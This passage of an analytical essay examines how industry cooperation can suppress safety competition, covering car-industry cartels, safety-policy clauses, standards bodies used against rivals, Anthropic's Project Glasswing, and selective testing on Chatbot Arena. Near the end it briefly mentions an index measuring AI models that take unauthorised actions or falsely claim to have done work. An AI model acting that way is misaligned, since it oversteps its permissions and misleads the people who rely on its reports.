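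In a footnote, Duniway considered what the companies could have gained. They would presumably have passed the cost of better devices on to buyers, so their only profit from delay came from the extra cars they sold at slightly lower prices. He thought it very unlikely that this profit came close to the cost of refitting the cars. An agreement of this kind can therefore earn the firms little and still do the public great damage, and a fine based on the firms' gains could be far too small to reflect the harm.

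### Recycling claims and washing powder

Firms can also agree not to publicize better performance, while leaving each other free to achieve it. In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 car manufacturers and the European carmakers' association, ACEA, about €458 million for colluding over the recycling of scrapped cars. For more than 15 years, the companies had agreed not to pay dismantlers for processing old cars and not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material went into a new one. The Commission concluded that the companies wanted to keep buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, because that could have pushed them to do more than the law required.

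On the same day, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority announced fines totalling about £78 million for ten manufacturers and two trade bodies. It found that the manufacturers had agreed not to advertise recyclability above the legal minimum of 85%. Mercedes-Benz also took part but was not fined in either case because it had reported the conduct.

Car buyers cannot see how recyclable a car is, so they rely on what the manufacturer says. Under the agreement, a company could still build a car that was 95% recyclable, but it could not advertise this to win customers, so its engineers would have had trouble justifying the expense. An agreement about advertising is also easier to police than one about design, because a company can read a rival's brochure the day it appears but may need years to learn that the rival is developing a cleaner engine. Quick detection makes a side agreement more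 stable, so AI developers too would find a ban on safety advertising easier to maintain than a limit on the safeguards themselves.

In the detergents case, cooperation on the environment led to ordinary price fixing. Through their trade association, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Henkel joined a programme to make washing powder less wasteful, partly by concentrating it so that each wash needed less. This required some coordination, because shoppers might otherwise mistake a smaller packet for a worse deal. But the companies also agreed not to lower prices when the packets shrank, and later to raise them. The European Commission found that the cartel had run from 2002 to 2005 in eight countries, and in April 2011 it fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever about €315 million in total. Henkel had reported the cartel and received immunity. The Commission noted that the environmental goal had not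 required the companies to coordinate prices.

The carmakers restrained competition on recycling itself, so a careful reader of their public claims might have noticed that the claims all stopped at the same figure. The detergent makers instead fixed prices, which they could have done alongside a good environmental programme, so an outside expert who checked only the programme's environmental results would have missed the cartel.

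### Conditional clauses in AI safety policies

AI developers already discuss safety thresholds with one another, and the companies that signed the White House Accord are due to set minimum internal standards for some controls. These standards would become a ceiling if the companies also agreed that none of them would set a stricter threshold, hold a model back for longer or tell customers that it tests more thoroughly. There is no public evidence of such an agreement. But some developers' policies describe how they may respond if a competitor is less careful.

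OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling severe risks from its models. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Later versions may differ.

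Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability level without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

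A clause of this kind can make developers more or less careful, depending on how customers behave. Suppose two developers both have strict safeguards and each earn a profit of 10. The table shows what a developer earns if it relaxes its safeguards, first while its rival stays strict and then if the rival follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Market | Both stay strict | One relaxes alone (its own profit) | Both relax (profit of each) |
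|---|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot judge safety, and accidents frighten them away from every developer | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| Customers can judge safety and prefer the stricter developer | 10 | 8 | 12 |

In the first market, a developer that expects its rival to stay strict will relax, because doing so raises its profit from 10 to 15. If the rival has announced that it will follow at once, relaxing lowers the profit from 10 to 7, so the clause deters relaxing and both stay strict.

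The second market produces the opposite result. A developer that relaxes its safeguards alone loses customers to its stricter rival and earns 8, so it has a reason to stay strict. But if the rival follows, the developer earns 12, because both companies save the cost of the safeguards and customers have nowhere safer to go. With the clause, each developer can expect its rival to follow, so it can relax its safeguards without losing customers.

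Nobody has measured which market AI developers are in, and it may depend on the customer. A bank may examine a model's safety record closely, while most people who use a free chatbot will not. OpenAI's condition that it would stay more protective than its rival makes the second outcome less likely, since customers would still have a safer choice. The condition also weakens the deterrent in the first market, because the rival would keep part of its advantage.

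### Why similar clauses do not prove an agreement

Two developers can adopt similar clauses without agreeing to do so. Each fears that it will lose customers, and perhaps its influence over the field, if it alone adopts strict safeguards. Each can also copy wording from the other's policy as soon as it is published. In the table, a developer is tempted to relax its safeguards because of what it *expects* its rival to do, and a public document is enough to create that expectation. The clauses are also public, unlike the understanding about AdBlue tanks, which stayed secret until Daimler reported it.

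Suppose that five developers set up a working group on tests of hacking skill. Before the first meeting, one of them plans to add safeguards once a model completes 30% of the test tasks. Afterwards all five publish a threshold of 50%. The group's engineers may have shown that the easiest tasks pose no real danger, in which case the higher threshold is simply better informed. The public documents look the same whether that happened or the five companies wanted to spare themselves the expense. (This example is invented too.)

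Internal records could show which of the two explanations is right. If the cautious developer's own researchers still considered 30% the right figure after the meeting, and its managers dropped it because the others had promised not to go lower, that would be strong evidence of an agreement. The states made a similar claim about the 1962 cars, alleging that some manufacturers would have acted sooner on their own. Evidence that the developers had told each other about unpublished thresholds, release dates or plans for safeguards would also matter. They would not need that information to exchange test methods, just as the German carmakers did not need to know each other's refill ranges to design a common filler neck.

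If one developer announced a stricter threshold and another complained that this broke an understanding, the complaint would suggest that the understanding existed. A request to leave a safety result out of a product launch because it made the other members look bad would also suggest an understanding. A request to remove details because they could help someone build a weapon would have an innocent explanation, but an investigator would have to check whether the deleted passage contained such details.

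Published safety policies are unlikely to include any of these facts. Someone who has only the policies can show that the developers have a motive to lower their safety standards when others do, and can ask them why they chose the same threshold, but this is far from enough to show that they colluded.

### How a common minimum can help

There is a serious argument for joint minimum standards. If customers cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, as in the first market in the table, a careful developer bears costs that its competitors avoid and may lose so much business that it gives up. A minimum that binds everyone removes this disadvantage, so each developer can afford safeguards it already wanted but could not pay for alone. Supporters of pacing agreements make a similar argument, although the legal position of those agreements is a separate matter.

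The argument supports a minimum standard, but it does not explain why a developer should be barred from exceeding that standard or from saying that it does. In the European diesel case, the companies made their agreement even though the law already set a minimum. In the American case, some manufacturers were allegedly ready to fit the crankcase device without waiting for the rest, so the risk of ruin for a careful company was not the problem there.

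Companies sometimes reply that strict enforcement will frighten them away from useful joint work. Chrysler said in 1969 that the government's charges would "inevitably inhibit" cooperation on pollution, according to Time. The worry is reasonable, particularly where the law is new. Volkswagen complained in 2021 that the Commission was breaking new legal ground, and the Commission took the novelty into account by lowering the fines. If engineers cannot tell which discussions are allowed, the cautious ones will avoid all of them, including those that would have made products safer.

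The later history of the American case suggests how a rule can reduce this uncertainty. In 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers tried to let the 1969 decree lapse. Curtis, in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981), set the arrangement aside after the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the department had skipped a legally required procedure. The parties then agreed on a revised version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which was to last five years.

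The revised judgment explicitly allowed joint research on pollution controls if the research was otherwise lawful. It barred the companies from agreeing to delay a device or restricting each other's decisions about when to install one. They could submit a joint statement to a regulator but could not agree to withhold individual statements, so a company that thought a stricter rule was feasible could still tell the government. If they agreed to limit publicity about research, they generally had to file a copy of the agreement with the Justice Department's antitrust division.

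AI developers could adopt the same distinctions without much change. They could design tests together and agree on a minimum threshold, while each stayed free to choose a stricter one, to apply it earlier and to tell regulators that the common threshold was too weak. The filing rule suits AI particularly well because some test results are too dangerous to publish. A complete ban on agreements to withhold research would therefore go too far, but an official who could read the agreement could check whether it covered dangerous details or merely embarrassing scores.

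Even without any agreement, a well-designed minimum standard can become the most that developers do. If a testing body gives every model that meets its minimum the same certificate and publishes nothing else, customers can't tell a developer that barely passes from one that has spent three times as much on safeguards. The second developer then has little commercial reason to keep spending the extra money. If the body also publishes how far each model exceeds the minimum, customers who care about safety can choose the better one. However, developers may then tune their models to the published score and neglect dangers that the test does not cover.

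## Standards written to keep out rivals or safer products

Companies that control a safety standard can use it against a competitor, because customers, insurers and inspectors tend to avoid a product that fails the standard even where the law allows it. This works without the competitor's agreement, and the competitor may take months to find out why it has stopped getting orders. In three American disputes, a newcomer with a different device or material accused established manufacturers of using an industry body to keep it out. Two won in court. The third lost because it sued too late, and no court decided whether its accusation was true.

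### A letter about boilers

A heating boiler can explode if it runs low on water, so it has a device that cuts off the fuel. McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for these cutoffs for decades. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, wrote a safety code for boilers that was only advisory, but 46 states adopted it. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code's rules on fuel cutoffs. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), after McDonnell & Miller lost a customer, James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking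 whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it in a way they expected to bring a negative answer, and McDonnell & Miller sent it under another executive's name. ASME's staff routinely passed such letters to the chairman, so Hardin wrote the reply to a letter he had helped draft. By calling the reply "unofficial", he avoided showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

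The answer warned that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. An appeals court later found the answer's reasoning flawed, because a device placed high enough above the danger level will cut off the fuel in time even with a delay.

Hydrolevel heard about the answer months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. ASME then confirmed that the code did not prohibit time delays, but its letter ended with a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. ASME investigated after a newspaper article in 1974, but it did not discover James's part in the original letter and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

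Boiler owners had a false reason to avoid Hydrolevel's cutoff, although no court found that it was safer than competing devices. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold all its assets, apart from the lawsuit, for salvage value. The Supreme Court held ASME liable even though James and Hardin may have acted only for their own benefit or their employers'. It reasoned that a standards body lends its reputation to its officials and is best placed to stop them from abusing it. If ignorance were a defence, the body would have a reason not to monitor its officials. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

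An AI testing body will receive questions like the one about time delays. For example, a developer might ask whether a filter that checks a model's answers a few seconds after the user sees them is an adequate safeguard. If a reviewer who works for a rival can reply alone, that reviewer can turn customers against the product without changing the standard.

### A packed meeting

Electrical wires run through walls inside tubes called conduit, and in 1980 almost all conduit was steel. Indian Head began offering plastic conduit, which it said was easier to bend, cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. It asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt into law with little or no change. One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed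 a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting.

Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. The companies paid over $100,000 for the recruits' membership and attendance. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. Few recruits had the technical documents needed to follow the meeting, and none spoke to explain their opposition. Plastic conduit lost 394 to 390. If all the recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured it 390 to 164.

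The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without violating them. A jury found Allied liable and awarded $3.8 million for lost profits, which antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court refused to protect Allied's conduct as political lobbying. It added that following an association's rules does not make such conduct lawful, because the rules may do too little to stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

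The jury also found that Allied believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe. Scientists had some reason to worry that it would burn and give off toxic fumes during fires in high-rise buildings. A company can therefore both fear a product and want to drive it off the market, so evidence of one motive does not rule out the other.

The fear about fumes mainly concerned tall buildings, but the vote kept plastic out of the code for all buildings. Where officials followed the code, someone building a two-storey house had to wait three years to use plastic, until the 1984 edition permitted it in buildings of fewer than three storeys.

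### The saw that stops

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a system that stops and retracts a table saw's blade when it detects contact with a person. The user gets a small nick instead of losing a finger. His company, SawStop, offered licences to the big toolmakers for about 8% of the wholesale price. Several were interested, and Ryobi reached a preliminary agreement in January 2002. By June all the talks had collapsed.

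SawStop alleged that toolmakers had agreed to boycott its technology for preventing finger injuries. According to SawStop's claims in the Fourth Circuit case *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), the toolmakers decided at a trade association's annual meeting in October 2001 that either all of them or none of them would adopt the technology, and then chose none. They allegedly feared lawsuits, because if one company sold safer saws, people injured by the other companies' saws could argue that those saws were defective.

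In 2002 SawStop asked Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that writes safety standards, to make the technology compulsory on all table saws. SawStop also alleged that the toolmakers controlled the relevant panel and voted as a bloc to defeat the proposal, and that they later arranged new standards for blade guards to impose unnecessary costs on the company.

In 2015 the Fourth Circuit dismissed both claims about standards because SawStop had described nothing beyond ordinary participation in a lawful process. It let the boycott claim continue against some of the toolmakers but warned that the claim might still fail. Those toolmakers asked the U.S. Supreme Court to intervene, and it declined in 2016. The Fourth Circuit ended the case in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), holding that SawStop had sued too late. SawStop had four years to sue once it knew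 enough to do so, which the court put at December 2003 at the latest, but it didn't sue until 2014.

The court never ruled that a boycott had taken place, and no jury heard the case. The judges did write in the 2018 opinion that the toolmakers were "working together—i.e., colluding" by 2003, but they were deciding when SawStop knew enough to sue, and they had to take the evidence in the light most favourable to SawStop.

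The toolmakers may have had reasons to refuse SawStop's technology without any agreement among themselves. The technology was untested in the marketplace, and SawStop itself estimated that fitting it to all table saws could take until 2008. It also did not prevent kickback, another common cause of injury. At least one person in the industry feared that users would neglect other safety features.

The potential harm was far greater than in the conduit case. The National Consumers League, a campaigning group, puts all blade injuries in the United States at 54,850 a year, including 4,000 amputations, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. Nobody knows how many of these injuries earlier licences would have prevented. SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004, so buyers could eventually choose one.

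SawStop also wanted a safety rule that would have hurt its competitors. In April 2003, Gass and others asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, to require protection against blade injuries, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). The agency's 2017 proposal would have required saws to limit a cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe approached the blade at one metre per second (Federal Register, 2025). The proposal named no product, and in principle any invention that met this limit would have complied.

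In 2024, SawStop offered to share a remaining key patent if the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) passed its proposed rule requiring safety devices on table saws. The Federal Trade Commission nevertheless objected in September 2025 that the rule would make every toolmaker use one company's patented technology, and the CPSC withdrew the proposal later that month. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that Altendorf and Felder had found ways around SawStop's patents. The rule might have saved many fingers and made SawStop a great deal of money. An AI developer with the best method for detecting misuse would be in a similar position if it campaigned for a standard that its competitors could meet only by using that method.

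### Who counts as a frontier developer

AI companies that write a standard can disadvantage a competitor before anyone tests its model, by choosing which developers the standard covers. Some laws decide coverage by the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials can check such numbers fairly easily, but a well-trained model below the threshold may be more dangerous than a poorly trained one above it. The alternative is to measure what models can do, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever chooses the tests.

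In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy calls for a self-regulatory organisation for AI that covers only developers above a clear threshold. He notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might begin with a handful of laboratories, and concludes that the members should not set the threshold. The difference in numbers matters because one of three founders can shape a rule to suit itself, which one brokerage among thousands can seldom do.

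Under a wide definition, the cost of tests would fall hardest on small developers. Suppose the required tests cost $5 million. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025% of it on testing, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. These figures are invented, and SAFA, the planned standards body, has published neither its tests nor its fees. A consortium that gave away its test software would narrow the gap. A narrow definition can also hurt small developers. If only members can get a certificate, and banks or government agencies buy only certified models, a company exempt from the rules loses those customers.

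Developers of open-weight models publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can download and run the models. These developers can't obey a rule that requires them to monitor every user or switch a model off after an incident. Such a rule addresses a real danger, since people who have the weights can strip out the safeguards, though it may look like a way to exclude open-weight developers. If a developer shows that its model cannot help with a weapon even after someone removes the safeguards, and the standard still rejects the model because nobody monitors its users, the rule protects a way of doing business more than the public.

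aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. This is right about the opportunity, but the newsletter gives no example of a rival's model that a threshold has delayed.

In Europe, the argument is over who sits on the committees that write AI standards. The AI Act leaves many technical details to standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Companies that follow these standards can be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the joint committee on AI came from companies or consultancies, and that civil society had far fewer seats. Defenders can answer that companies employ most of the people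 who know how to write such standards, and that national standards bodies, not individual experts, cast the formal votes.

Counting seats shows who could influence the standards, but not what they did. It may even be a poor measure of who could influence them. James and Hardin needed only two seats, and one packed meeting decided the outcome at the fire association even though its members came from labour, universities, insurers and the fire service. Comparing successive drafts would reveal more, especially if it showed who proposed each weakening of the text and whether the committee accepted it over the objections of people with no product to sell.

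### Project Glasswing

AI companies can also gain an advantage from early access to a restricted model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

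The partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important systems, and to share information and best practices with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. The partners' agreements contained confidentiality terms, which the partners had requested, according to an Anthropic statement in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In May, Anthropic loosened these terms, letting partners tell outside companies, governments and the press what they had found.

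Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, warned that the project might break antitrust law. Google could use the model to secure its browser, an advantage its smaller competitors lacked. The group included CrowdStrike but not smaller security firms, and it also left out OpenAI, Meta and Oracle. Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. She also feared that the partners' best practices might become industry standards that outsiders had no part in writing. She recalled that OpenAI had once held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms never occurred. Singh wanted the Justice Department to review the project's terms, but she did not claim that any partner had misused its access.

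The security case for restricting access to Mythos Preview is that a general release would have given attackers the model before maintainers could repair the flaws it had found. Anthropic reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to take complete control of a machine. Maintainers have since patched these flaws, but thousands of others remained unpatched when Anthropic announced the project. The claims about the model's abilities come from the company that sells it, but the patches are evidence that at least some of the flaws were real.

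In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements. This answers part of Singh's complaint about unclear criteria, but the choice still favours large companies. Suppose two browsers contain the same flaw, and one has 500 million users and the other 2 million. Repairing the larger one first protects far more people, but it also lets the larger company advertise a safer browser while its competitor remains exposed. The "head start" over attackers that Anthropic says the project gives the partners' defenders is unavoidably also an advantage over competitors.

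The situation has changed since Singh wrote. OpenAI announced its own security programme, Daybreak, in May, so it had such tools despite being outside Glasswing. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access. Qualifying security teams, including those at small firms, can apply, and the Glasswing members will move into it. In June some of the restrictions came from the government. Hale (2026), in *'Way out of line'*, reported that a US order restricting foreign access had led Anthropic to withdraw two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users, and that the order faced a lawsuit.

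### Evidence of exclusion

Critics of the large AI companies often treat their safety proposals as a way to block competition. When the companies asked for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase describes a motive, but motives can be mixed. In the conduit case, Allied wanted to keep plastic out and also believed that it was dangerous, so evidence about how a restriction works is more useful than evidence about motive.

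| What to examine | Suggests exclusion | Suggests a justified restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Only the members' own experts can find it | Experts with no stake can reproduce it |
| Breadth | The restriction covers uses where the danger does not arise | It covers the dangerous uses and little else |
| Members' products | They pass with the feature that disqualifies an outsider | They fail for the same reason |
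| Refusals | Members' competitors fail more often than similar applicants | Results follow the published criteria, whoever applies |
| Duration | It continues after the danger has passed | It ends or loosens as the danger falls |

None of these signs is conclusive. A real danger may at first be visible only to the developer that built the model, and a restriction may be too broad because its drafters were in a hurry. But when several signs are present, the exclusion is less likely to be accidental. In the boiler case, correct installation removed the stated danger, and the man who declared the device dangerous had helped write the inquiry he was answering.

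Glasswing's breadth and duration make it look more like a justified restriction, since Anthropic kept selling its other models and widened access in June and again in October. Much less is public about refusals. Researchers would need a list of applicants, with the reasons for each decision, to see whether competitors of Google or CrowdStrike did worse than equally qualified companies that compete with no partner. They would also need to know whether any partner had a say in admissions. Anthropic says it made the choices itself, whereas the SawStop allegation was that competitors decided together whom to shut out. An email from a partner asking Anthropic to refuse a competitor would make the two cases much more alike.

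In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months. If some of them release such models without strong safeguards, attackers will no longer need Anthropic's, and refusing a legitimate security firm will protect very few people. A refusal that made sense in April 2026 would then need a new justification.

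## Selective testing and withheld results

A developer with access to a respected test can use it to mislead customers without falsifying anything, by controlling which results they see. True results shown selectively can be as misleading as the false figures that bankers submitted to rig LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

The simplest method is for a developer to test its model in private and publish only the good results. It can also test several versions of the model and publish the best score, even if customers get a different version. If the developer sees the test questions early, perhaps because it quietly paid for the benchmark, it can train the model to answer them.

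A contract may also give developers a veto over publication. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 models to see whether they help with fraud, and six fail. If the developers of those six block publication of their results, the public sees only 14 results, all of them passes. A veto misleads outsiders most when they don't know which models the evaluator tested, because readers who knew it had tested 20 could guess why six were missing.

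Competitors who test each other's models may also come to expect that none will publicise another's failures. Such an understanding would resemble the carmakers' promise not to advertise recyclability above the legal minimum. Even if each company reported accurately on its own models, a customer who read every report would not learn what the companies know about each other's models. No public evidence shows that AI developers have such an understanding.

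### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model. Random error makes their scores vary independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of scores fall between 90 and 110. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the published score will average about 115.

For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected exaggeration is the standard deviation times a factor that depends only on the number of tries. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it grows as follows:

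| Number of tries | Average amount by which the best score exceeds the true average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

The first few extra tries make the most difference. When a test measures a dangerous skill, the developer will want the lowest score, which falls with extra tries just as the highest score rises. Selection has an even larger effect when the test has a pass mark. A model with a 20% chance of passing a safety test has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

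In practice, versions of a model also differ in quality, so picking the highest score partly selects for a better model. Suppose real differences between versions have a standard deviation of 6 points and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 8, so that the scores still have a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten scores will again exceed the average by about 15.4 points, but only about 5.5 of those points reflect a better model. The other 9.9 will disappear, on average, when someone repeats the test.

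### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective testing in AI is Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. For most of its history, the ranking measured which answers people liked and had little to do with safety. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The organisers convert these votes into scores, and a model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the votes between them.

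Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose chief executive later accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. This commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, although they disclosed it and worked with researchers from several universities.

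The study found that Meta had 27 anonymous versions of its models on the main ranking between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for questions about images. Reka, a start-up, had one private version, and academic laboratories had none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of these versions.

Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. The organisation behind the ranking, then called LMArena, disagreed. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* had already said publicly that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for, and Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, at least twice as many as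 OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena also promised that its next policy would explicitly allow developers to test several versions. This suggests that the old policy had not made this clear, and a small laboratory could easily have read it and entered only one model.

The two sides also disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect. In a summary, they put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, but in the main text they put it at about 50 points for 20 versions, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Under the simple formula above, these figures imply standard deviations of roughly 65, 27 and 5 points. LMArena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and that choice accounts for nearly all of the disagreement.

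In a live experiment in March 2025, the researchers entered the same small Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. This is true, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10, so a developer that entered 27 identical models and kept the best score would gain about 20 points without improving the model.

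The gain does shrink as new users vote on the released model, as LMArena says, but the developer can advertise the first score on launch day. In a second trial, two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The margins of error overlap a little here too, so the gap may be partly real and partly luck.

### What the users' questions were worth

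Developers also received users' questions from the contests and could use them to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, whose developers publish more than the weights, together received 8.9%. LMArena objected that the study undercounted open models and put their share at 40.9%. The study's figures for the two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

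The study and LMArena disagree on whether contests were distributed fairly. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of contests, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. LMArena said it deliberately showed the best models more often to please its users, and that the biggest laboratories often had several of the best. The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially listed as retired.

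To estimate the value of the data, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena, with another AI model judging the answers. Against a Llama model of similar size, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data improved the model's performance on questions like the Arena's but did not make it more knowledgeable.

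LMArena fairly objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so a developer might not gain as much on the live ranking. ArenaHard usually ranks models in nearly the same order as the Arena does, but this may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. However, the live ranking does reuse questions. In the sample Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

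Singh and colleagues show that Chatbot Arena treated developers unequally, but they present no messages or testimony showing that Meta, Google or anyone else agreed with the organisers to disadvantage competitors. They think some of the problems grew gradually out of design choices and concessions to large developers.

### What Chatbot Arena has changed

In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 ranked on Chatbot Arena to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the downloadable version to the ranking.

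The rules have since become stricter. By September 2025 LMArena (2025) explicitly allowed every developer to test several versions and kept a public list of retired models. If a model collected votes before its release, its score counted as preliminary until enough new votes had come in. The organisation later shortened its name to Arena. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score before its model's general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it has been retested.

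In October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allowed developers to test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version during its test. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. The policy includes neither rule, so readers who see a high score can't tell how many versions the developer tried before getting it.

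On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they take unauthorised actions, falsely claim to have done work, or fail in similar ways, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which users gave them real tasks. If developers can privately test several versions of a model on this index too, the same selection effect will apply to a safety score.

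### Who may withhold a safety result

The existing joint arrangements for safety testing give developers very different amounts of control over bad news.

| | MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark | OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests | Frontier Model Forum's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the raw results | MLCommons, which runs the official test | The company that ran the test | The members that receive them |
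| Who may withhold them | MLCommons, and in the first round some sponsors | Probably each tester, for its own tests | Any member, because sharing is voluntary |
| What the public gets | A grade for each listed model | Two reports on named models | General progress updates |

Developers can prepare for MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark on a practice test that uses the same private evaluation software, but MLCommons runs the official test itself. A lucky practice score won't help as long as the official questions are new. A developer that cites its grade must state the language, the benchmark version, the exact system tested and the date it looked up the grade. MLCommons treats any change to a system's settings as a new system, so a developer can't pass with cautious settings and then claim the grade for a less cautious version.

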